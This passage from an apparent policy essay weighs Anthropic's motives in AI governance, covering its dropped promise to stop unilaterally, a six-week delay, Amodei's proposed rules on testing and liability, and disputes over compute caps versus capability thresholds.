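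Anthropic may have dropped its promise to stop alone in February because such a promise makes little sense in a race and only a shared limit can work, or because keeping it might have become expensive. Anthropic would be expected to ask for coordination in either case, so its conduct while it waits is better evidence of its motives. A six-week delay counts for something, though much less than a binding promise. Anthropic alone decided when the delay should start and will decide when security and alignment are good enough to end it. Bachelet's phrase "adequate safeguards" left governments with much the same freedom.

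### The argument over terms

Parts of Amodei's November proposal would burden Anthropic. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that American states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with it. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. By contrast, NSO spent its lobbying money on trying to get off a blacklist, and spyware vendors have not asked for comparable limits on their own work.

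The remaining disagreements are about the terms that would determine how much anyone slows down. Lifland wants a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Inspectors can measure computing power, but deciding whether safety has improved enough requires judgment, and the companies know their models best. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns that developers keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

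The terms also affect who benefits. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the field when it asked everyone to slow down, and a limit on progress tends to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei wants to keep chip export controls while seeking China's cooperation, an approach that would help American companies as well as American security. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

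These requests weaken part of the industry obstacle to binding rules, because legislators who propose such rules can now quote the heads of the companies that would have to obey them. They help the case for a pause much less. Amodei, whose public requests have gone furthest, still rejects a pause and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would currently make that judgement itself.
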